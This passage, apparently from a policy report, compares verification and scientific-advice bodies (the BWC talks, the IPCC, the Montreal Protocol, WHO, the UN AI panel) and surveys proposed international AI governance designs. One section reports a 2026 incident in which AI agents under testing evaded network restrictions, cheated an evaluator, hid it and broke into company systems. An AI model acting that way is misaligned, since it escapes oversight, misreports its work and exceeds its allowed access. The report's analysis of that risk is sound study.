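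Most delegations wanted to finish the talks on the basis of this text. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it and that no redrafting could make it acceptable. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations ended. That December the United States proposed abolishing the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their five-yearly Review Conference for a year. The mandate still formally exists.

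### The objections and the answers to them

The American case against an inspectorate began with biology. Material accounting works for plutonium because, unlike bacteria, it does not multiply. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divides once an hour and has enough food, forty doublings produce about a trillion cells (2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²), or roughly a gram, in less than two days. A state can therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a frozen vial. Equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons programme, since the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon.

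Defenders of the protocol replied that inspectors would look for things that did not fit a site's declared purpose, as UN inspectors had done in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq said its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, and the inspectors never caught it producing weapons. But they traced Iraq's purchases of growth medium, which is used to feed bacteria, through the suppliers. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents in bulk. So some accounting for materials is possible in biology, although these inspectors needed four years and had powers that only a defeated country would accept.

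A second objection was that a weapons laboratory can be small enough to hide. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that a Pentagon agency had tested this by building a small germ plant in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment, to see whether anyone would notice. The protocol's supporters answered that a state building an arsenal for war needs more than a fermenter, because it also has to test the weapons, fill them and train people to use them. They also argued that declarations would make hiding riskier, since an undeclared plant would be a violation whatever investigators found inside. These arguments are convincing for a programme the size of Biopreparat, but much less so for one that needs only a few kilograms of agent.

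Drug companies worried about their trade secrets, and American firms lobbied hard against routine visits. They had a better case than chemical companies, because someone who steals a microbe may be able to use it to make the product, whereas a stolen chemical sample only reveals the recipe. However, the draft let hosts restrict access and did not require them to give samples on routine visits. Britain and several other countries had held trial visits at working plants and reported that inspectors could learn something useful without exposing trade secrets.

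These protections strengthened the fourth objection. If the host decides what inspectors see, a cheating government can pass a visit and then cite it as proof of innocence. American officials therefore argued that the protocol would expose honest companies without catching dishonest states. Both claims can be true, because an honest host shows inspectors more than a dishonest one does, though critics called them contradictory. The protocol's defenders argued more persuasively that inspectors did not have to reach a verdict. They could report what they had seen and what the host had refused to show, and governments could weigh that alongside their own intelligence. Otherwise governments would have to rely on intelligence alone, which had led them to badly underestimate the Soviet programme.

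The secret plant in Nevada also suggests that the United States had a motive for opposing the protocol that had little to do with whether inspections work. The United States had not mentioned the plant in its yearly reports under the convention, and the protocol would have made declarations on biodefence compulsory. Consensus might have failed even with American support, because Iran, China and others wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments refused.

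### Where the talks stand in 2026

For two decades the parties mostly avoided discussing verification. In December 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its agenda included verification, and it worked under the same consensus rule. The parties urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date, and its last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a message to the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to obtain, while the convention had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

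The proposals the group is now discussing fall well short of the 2001 protocol. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair has since revised several times, would set up another working group to develop verification measures. The new group would consider declarations, on-site checks, investigations and "options for the possible establishment of a dedicated organization". It would report to the Review Conference after next, due in 2032. Even if this schedule holds, a decision on inspectors would come more than thirty years after the first attempt failed.

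States are closer to agreeing on a system for scientific advice. The same draft proposes a group to which every party could nominate one expert, and a smaller committee of up to 25 to write reports. Members would serve in a personal capacity for three years, renewable once, and would have no say over policy. Their reporting powers follow those of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Governments would keep firm control of the agenda, since a Review Conference would have to agree the broad themes by consensus. The draft would also enlarge the support unit from four posts to at least seven.

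Developing countries want a parallel mechanism to help them with peaceful biotechnology in return for the science mechanism. Negotiators have treated the two as a pair, even putting their paragraphs in matching order. The old dispute over export controls has returned with this demand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on the science mechanism in August but deep disagreement over transfers of materials and technology.

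CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by Richard Guthrie, a longtime observer of the convention, describes broad support for the draft and names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, but no part binds them until they accept the whole. On the first day of the ninth session, several delegations reopened wording they had already settled in private. The United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" verification. A year earlier President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system.

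In December 2025, delegates from 119 states parties came to Geneva for their most recent annual meeting, which was planned to last three days, and closed it on the first day. The BWC *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they could not agree on their rules of procedure or programme of work.

### Which obstacles were technical

Biology rules out an inspectorate like the IAEA's. Inspectors would have no significant quantity to look for, whatever the money or goodwill available, because a stock can disappear and regrow within days. Small sites are also a technical obstacle, probably a worse one than in 2001, because laboratories can now order synthetic DNA and do more in less space. Better genetic sequencing helps inspectors identify organisms from tiny traces, but only once they are in the right building.

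Chemical inspectors also face dual-use plants, trade secrets and a ban that depends on intent, yet governments accepted their imperfect checks in 1993. Similar checks on biology would have been weaker. They would have had a fair chance of exposing something like Biopreparat, with its large plants and thousands of staff, but would probably have missed something like the plant in Nevada. Whether such checks were worth having was a political judgement, and most of the negotiating governments thought they were.

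Several of the convention's gaps have no technical cause. Investigating a suspicious outbreak is ordinary epidemiology, as Meselson's team showed in Sverdlovsk, but a veto can stop the Security Council from ordering an investigation. Governments could make their yearly reports compulsory, or pay for more than four staff, without any advance in microbiology. The disputes that held up the talks in 2026 are about export controls, the role of consensus and who may pay into a trust fund, not microbiology.

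## Expert panels that advise governments without inspecting them

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have come much closer to agreeing on scientific advisers than on inspectors. Governments generally find advisers easier to accept because an adviser has no right to enter a laboratory or accuse anyone of cheating. But advice can still have a strong effect if governments agree beforehand how they will use it. Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, they can turn expert findings into binding limits in about a year. Neither the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) nor the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI is linked to rules in this way.

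### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. A plenary of about 195 governments runs it by consensus. The plenary sets the budget, commissions reports and approves the outline of each. It also elects a bureau of 34 scientists, who run the work for one assessment cycle. The bureau chooses the authors, mostly from government nominees.

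The IPCC's authors are volunteers who assess published research and do no original research for the panel. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and then experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 report received about 78,000 comments, and its authors had to record a response to each. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments fairly.

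At the last stage, government delegates go through each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a session that lasts a week or more. The summary is usually a few dozen pages long. Any delegation can block a sentence, and the lead authors attend and can reject any change that contradicts their chapters. The plenary also accepts the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, but does not negotiate its text.

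### What approval gains and what it costs

Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. In August 2021 the plenary, which includes the big oil exporters, approved the finding that human activity has unequivocally warmed the planet. Climate negotiators therefore seldom have to argue over the cause of warming and can spend their time on who should do what about it.

However, approving a summary does not commit a government to supporting the report or staying in the IPCC. In October 2018 the plenary approved the summary of a report that the UN climate conference had requested on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped that conference from "welcoming" the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

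The summaries lose candour mostly because delegates remove material. At a session in Berlin in 2014, they struck out charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, because the groupings might have influenced which countries had to cut emissions. They also removed about three quarters of a section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the underlying chapter. The full report kept this material, but far fewer ministers read it than read the summary.

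Government approval also does not catch scientific mistakes. The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Delegates never debated the claim because it was in a chapter rather than the summary. After the error came to light, an outside body of science academies reviewed the IPCC's procedures, and in 2011 the plenary adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

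Approval is also slow. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. At four sessions in a row up to October 2025, governments could not agree when the main reports of the current cycle should appear. Some wanted them ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others objected that this would rush scientists in poorer countries.

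The bargain makes most sense where findings change slowly and some governments have strong reasons to deny them. Both are true of climate science, where the main conclusions of a five-year-old summary are usually still sound. Some governments also have strong reasons to deny findings about AI, but those findings change quickly.

### How advice on the ozone layer becomes law

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties must review the controls at least every four years and convene panels of experts before each review. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, and another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on which substitutes exist and what they cost. Governments do not negotiate the wording of these reports.

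Under the protocol's adjustment rule, the parties can use the reports to change binding deadlines. Suppose the technology panel finds that refrigerator makers could give up a listed chemical five years before the deadline. Any party may then propose an earlier deadline, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the parties meet. The parties first seek consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. Six months after official notification, the new deadline binds every party that had accepted limits on that chemical, including any that voted against the change. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that objects can avoid it only by leaving the protocol.

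The parties have used this rule repeatedly, always by consensus. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as CFC substitutes, ten years earlier than planned.

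An adjustment cannot add a new chemical to the list. That requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment covering hydrofluorocarbons, another group of substitutes, which do little harm to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The United States ratified it six years later. Governments gave up their individual veto only over the pace of controls they had already accepted in principle, which is probably why they were willing to do so.

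The technology panel has always included people from industry, since they know best whether a substitute works in a real factory. Some of them work for companies that sell the substitute or the chemical it would replace. The parties decided to manage these conflicts of interest with rules on disclosure and recusal, because the panel would have lost much of its knowledge without industry members.

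Independent scientists have exposed cheating under the Montreal Protocol without an inspectorate. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although governments reported almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The scientists did not need China's permission because the gas had spread to other countries, where they could sample the air.

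Ozone depletion was an easier problem than most. Fairly few companies made the chemicals, substitutes arrived quickly, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to cover developing countries' costs. The adjustment rule let governments take advantage of these conditions quickly, but it would have achieved little without them.

### How experts advise on health emergencies

A review every four years would be too slow for an epidemic, so the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, let one official act on expert advice within days. That official, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

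The Director-General first consults an emergency committee, choosing its members from a standing roster of experts. At least one member should be a nominee of the country where the outbreak began. That country may put its case to the committee, but neither the country nor the committee can block the Director-General's decision. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed doing so and six supported it.

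The experts' hesitation can still delay a declaration. When the committee first met about COVID-19, on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were divided, and Tedros waited. They met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which Tedros made the same day.

Governments probably tolerate so much discretion because a declaration obliges them to do very little. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, on travel for example, which expire after three months unless renewed. States may ignore them, and in 2020 many closed their borders against WHO's advice.

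WHO also learned that secrecy is a poor defence against outside influence. During the swine flu emergency of 2009–10 it withheld the names of nearly all the committee's members to protect them from pressure, which led critics to suspect that drug companies were behind the decision. An outside review found no evidence of this but criticised the secrecy, and WHO now publishes the members' names.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

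In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, based on existing research, and may add shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects they choose. Like the IPCC, the Panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has no regulatory power and brings together governments and other interested groups each year.

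The resolution restricts the Panel to non-military matters, and the members have concluded that this excludes the military side of chemical and biological misuse. They therefore cannot advise on the kinds of use that led governments to create nuclear and chemical inspectors. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during a session that begins in September 2027.

#### How the UN chose the members

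More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025 for members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General then recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The Inquirer quotes an American delegate who complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel.

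No more than two members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel's *Panel Members* lists two members under the United States, but its biographies show that at least five others, listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Italy and Saint Kitts and Nevis, work at American universities or companies. The nationality limit ensures that members come from many countries, but it does less to ensure that they work in many countries.

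The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. At their first meeting, in March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

#### Safeguards against governments and companies

Each Panel member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Neither governments nor UN officials approve what the Panel writes, though the Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year. The UN's digital technologies office coordinates the secretariat, but the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

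This distance from governments was disputed. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a way for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and that richer countries firmly opposed any opening for government influence. Suspicion about individual members has persisted despite this distance. Before the appointments, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

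Governments agreed much more readily that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Other members hold senior posts at companies elsewhere, including Andrei Neznamov at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI, and Román Orús at Multiverse Computing in Spain.

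The case for including company experts is that much of the knowledge about the most capable AI systems is inside companies, and a panel of outsiders might miss it. The same argument applied to the ozone treaty's technology panel, but that panel has detailed rules on recusal. The AI Panel's members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures or say when a member should step aside.

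Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) but not how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They propose published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor could tie to a particular piece of work. The first two would cost little and would address most of the concern about Panel members who work for companies.

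#### The first report

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. Its main warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The members listed questions they could not yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic.

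According to its disclaimer, the report reflects a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues misquote this as saying that no member endorses every point, but their underlying complaint is fair. According to the report, the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but readers cannot easily tell which findings divided the members. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the Panel criticises AI developers for assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

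#### The September 2026 brief on AI agents

The Panel's first thematic brief dealt with a security breach that summer by AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by taking many steps on their own. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the restrictions on their network access. They communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

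The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on steering an autonomous AI system, keeping it within limits or shutting it down. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in this incident. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did.

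The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and other fields as options for governments. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but its blunter press release suggests what it prefers. The release includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and a member's call to develop new safeguards.

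### Independence compared with the IPCC

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from government nominees | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Choice of subjects | The plenary of governments | The Panel, within its mandate |
| Final wording of the summary | Governments, line by line, with the authors | The Panel |
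| Outside review | Two rounds, with a recorded reply to each comment | None required by the resolution |
| Conflicts of interest | A standing committee reviews confidential disclosures | Members disclose, but the resolution sets no procedure for review |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year |

On paper, it is fairly clear that governments cannot filter the Panel's findings as they filter the IPCC's, although Tucker and colleagues consider this unclear. The resolution gives governments no power of approval, and the Panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review. Governments cannot delete a chart from its reports, but they can still put pressure on it through funding and through the coming decision on whether to continue it.

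The Panel is less well protected against its own members' biases. An IPCC author who overstates a finding faces thousands of outside comments and scrutiny from delegates whose governments would like the finding to be wrong. The resolution allows the Panel to consult outside experts but does not require it to. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. That emphasis may well be right, but the Panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects.

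In return, the Panel can publish quickly. Its brief on AI agents came out about two months after the events it describes. In its July report, the Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times, a thousandfold increase, in the six years between one IPCC-style report and the next. If governments had to approve the Panel's work line by line, it would be obsolete before they finished.

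The Panel also gives up the IPCC's main advantage. No government has endorsed the Panel's findings, so any government can dismiss them without contradicting itself. As a compromise, governments could approve a short list of findings every few years while the Panel kept publishing freely in between.

### Whether shared evidence has to come before regulation

UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* with the words "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand". Lawmakers do need some idea of what they are regulating, but Guterres does not conclude, as some people do, that governments should agree on the evidence before they make rules. At the report's launch he told governments "Do not wait", in remarks published by the United Nations (2026), and he has since called for a framework with independent oversight.

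The history of the ozone treaty counts against the stronger claim. Chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and an international assessment in the mid-1980s supported the theory. But when governments signed the treaty in September 1987, scientists had not yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. They firmly linked it to CFCs over the following months. Governments began with a modest cut in CFCs, and the treaty's own panels then gave them grounds for deeper cuts.

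The IPCC gave governments a shared assessment of climate change in 1990, before they signed a framework convention in 1992. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Agreement on the science has not been enough to make governments accept costly limits.

There are better arguments for giving evidence priority. A rule made too early may target the wrong thing and then be hard to remove. The Panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Most countries also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so without a shared source they would have to rely on what American and Chinese companies tell them. These are good reasons to build evidence quickly, but they don't require governments to postpone all rules until it is complete. The Panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma",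 in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on.

The harm from a premature rule depends largely on how easily governments can change it. The ozone treaty's parties could start with limited knowledge because they had a procedure for changing the treaty's numbers without a new ratification. An AI treaty without such a procedure would have to be nearly right from the start, so its negotiators would have more reason to wait.

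Regulation can also produce evidence. The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to report every year how much of each listed chemical they produce and trade, and the expert panels use those figures. The Panel on AI has no comparable source. Its September brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the research group METR and published studies, and the panel had no right to demand more. The panel observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Governments that wait for better evidence before requiring companies to report incidents will delay one source of that evidence.

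## The bodies proposed for AI and what they borrow

The UN's scientific panel can advise governments about AI, but it cannot demand information or enforce anything. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed international bodies with stronger powers. Their proposals borrow from the IAEA, the OPCW and the IPCC, and from organisations that deal with aviation, money laundering and particle physics. Two proposals that cite the IAEA can still differ on who decides whether a laboratory may continue its work.

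### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions, and most later proposals resemble at least one of them. Its authors included several people who worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel.

| Institution | Its job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
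| Commission on Frontier AI | Report what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | IPCC, the ozone treaty's scientific panel | Political pressure, little settled science |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA, civil aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies | Persuading states to join, keeping up with the technology |
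| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Gavi (a vaccine alliance), the IAEA's fuel bank, the international owner of nuclear technology proposed after 1945 | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models to work on safety | CERN (the particle physics laboratory), the ITER fusion project | Getting access to companies' models, drawing researchers away from them |

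Governments have since created a UN panel much like the commission. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build agreement on such an uncertain subject, and they wanted a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers. The UN panel has one, because its members write their reports without government approval.

The governance organisation is what people usually mean by an "IAEA for AI". It would set standards and help governments apply them. Its most important power would be monitoring compliance, but Ho and colleagues leave open whether it would have that power and describe a range of forms monitoring could take. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a stronger form, an international body checks whether each country has suitable rules and enforces them. In the most intrusive,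 inspectors enter data centres.

The collaborative would reward its members with access to powerful AI systems, which could spread the danger it was meant to control. The IAEA has largely escaped this problem because it can help a hospital use radiation to treat cancer without bringing the country much closer to a bomb. A general-purpose AI system that helps design medicines may also help design poisons. Ho and colleagues suggest strict limits on moving the collaborative's models, and perhaps excluding states that are likely to misuse them.

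### Certifying countries instead of companies

Civil aviation offers a model for regulating companies worldwide without sending international inspectors to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Each government would license and supervise its own companies, and the organisation would check whether the government was doing so properly. Their summary for GovAI, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization among the models for the proposal.

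*International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests penalising jurisdictions that fail certification by having states ban imports of their goods if AI was used to make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, says that a state would also have to restrict its own trade in AI products with uncertified states before it could be certified. Each new member would therefore add to the pressure on countries that had not joined.

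The organisation would be more powerful than ICAO, the aviation body on which it is modelled. ICAO audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it does not issue certificates or impose bans. The United States and the European Union each decide which countries' airlines they will admit. Ho and colleagues are imprecise on this point when they write that states keep out flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

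The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, is a closer match. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. It has about forty members and no founding treaty, but many states outside it adopt its standards because they think doing so serves their own interests. Trager and colleagues accept that their organisation might also start without a treaty.

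Certification keeps foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets, which should make it easier to accept than an inspectorate. But the international body judges a country's system of supervision, so it may never hear about one reckless laboratory in a well-run country. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its riskiest work into a military programme without losing its certificate.

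### Where the rules would begin

Trager and colleagues propose that a company should need a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. Most of the proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues include a similar threshold. The thresholds are based on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable and a regulator can estimate the number before training starts.

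The proposed compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the nuclear and chemical treaties, has the lowest, at 10²¹ operations. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty starts at 10²³, Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic, while the highest would have covered GPT-4 and almost nothing before it.

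The rules that apply above a compute threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. Most designs let a company train a model above it if the company passes certain checks. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ operations, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil have also proposed an international consortium with a monopoly on the largest models. These plans revive the American idea of 1946 that an international body should own the dangerous part of a technology instead of inspecting other owners.

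The reviewers also found disagreement about legal form. Bilge, PauseAI, and Miotti and Wasil all want a treaty that creates a new institution. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas prefer a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and then negotiate detailed protocols. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect neither soon and would build on the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary commitments. The framework approach has a mixed record. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed binding limits two years later, but their 1992 climate convention has led to much weaker results.

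### An agency with a chip agreement behind it

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor individual companies and their data centres, and might eventually inspect them. Its two tasks, copied from the IAEA's Statute, would be to spread the benefits of advanced AI and to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody developed it unsafely.

Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages over years or decades. First, governments' AI safety institutes would test new advanced models and share their results. Governments would then turn the institutes' common methods into standards, and the agency would check that companies followed them, at first by reading what the companies publish. Inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small, with rules for research reactors and small power reactors, and agreed its full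 inspection model only in the early 1970s.

The comparison with the IAEA is loose when it comes to safeguards. Belfield uses this nuclear term for rules on how to develop AI safely, but the IAEA's safeguards are meant to detect governments diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's standards on reactor safety are mostly voluntary, so an agency that could check whether companies obeyed safety rules would have more authority over safety than the IAEA has ever had.

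A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would give the agency its strength. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a country could not stock up once and then ignore the rules. Belfield would build the agreement on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. The agreement would need only a few countries at first, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain.

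This would also be stricter than the NPT. Article III of the NPT forbids exports of nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless the material will be under safeguards, but it does not require the IAEA to approve of the buyer's other activities. Under the chip agreement, a country could lose its supply because one company had trained a model without permission.

Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because the export controls are aimed at China. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the start. An AI agency without China could harmonise rules among friendly governments but could not reassure them about their main rival.

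### A treaty run by national testing institutes

Scholefield and colleagues used their review to design a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Companies could develop models above a compute threshold only if examiners found the risk acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian systems, and the authors think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

The national AI safety institutes would be the examiners. They would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as the technology changed. They would also test models at intervals during training, with access to the models' inner workings. An institute could require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a set level. Regulators in some other dangerous industries already use such levels. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to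 keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year.

Accredited private auditors would check companies' security and management. Firms that rent out computing power would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much each used. Scholefield and colleagues say only that an international institution "may be beneficial" for inspections, since it could reduce suspicion between states.

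The paper is unclear about who could stop a training run. Its summary gives an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but under its detailed provisions the institutes judge the risk and the states parties must then ensure that development pauses. Either way, governments would have no vote between the experts' finding and the duty to act on it, which would give the experts more influence than any nuclear or chemical inspector has.

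But the experts would be less independent than this suggests. Governments set up the institutes as national bodies, so their staff do not serve in a personal capacity. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get the deepest access only to models developed in its own country, and that the others would have to accept its results. In that case, an American institute would judge American companies. The provisions include no procedure for settling disagreements between institutes. The network also had no obvious Chinese member when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, because five separate institutions in China shared the work that a single institute does elsewhere.

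### A council of two

The strictest and most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

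The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. States must also ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the computing needed to train it. Scher and colleagues dislike this research ban but consider it necessary, because better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run at the legal limit could match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.

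#### Who would govern

An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement. The Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. It would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General, and each Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Council members would also pay the regular budget, so either country could cripple the work by withholding its share.

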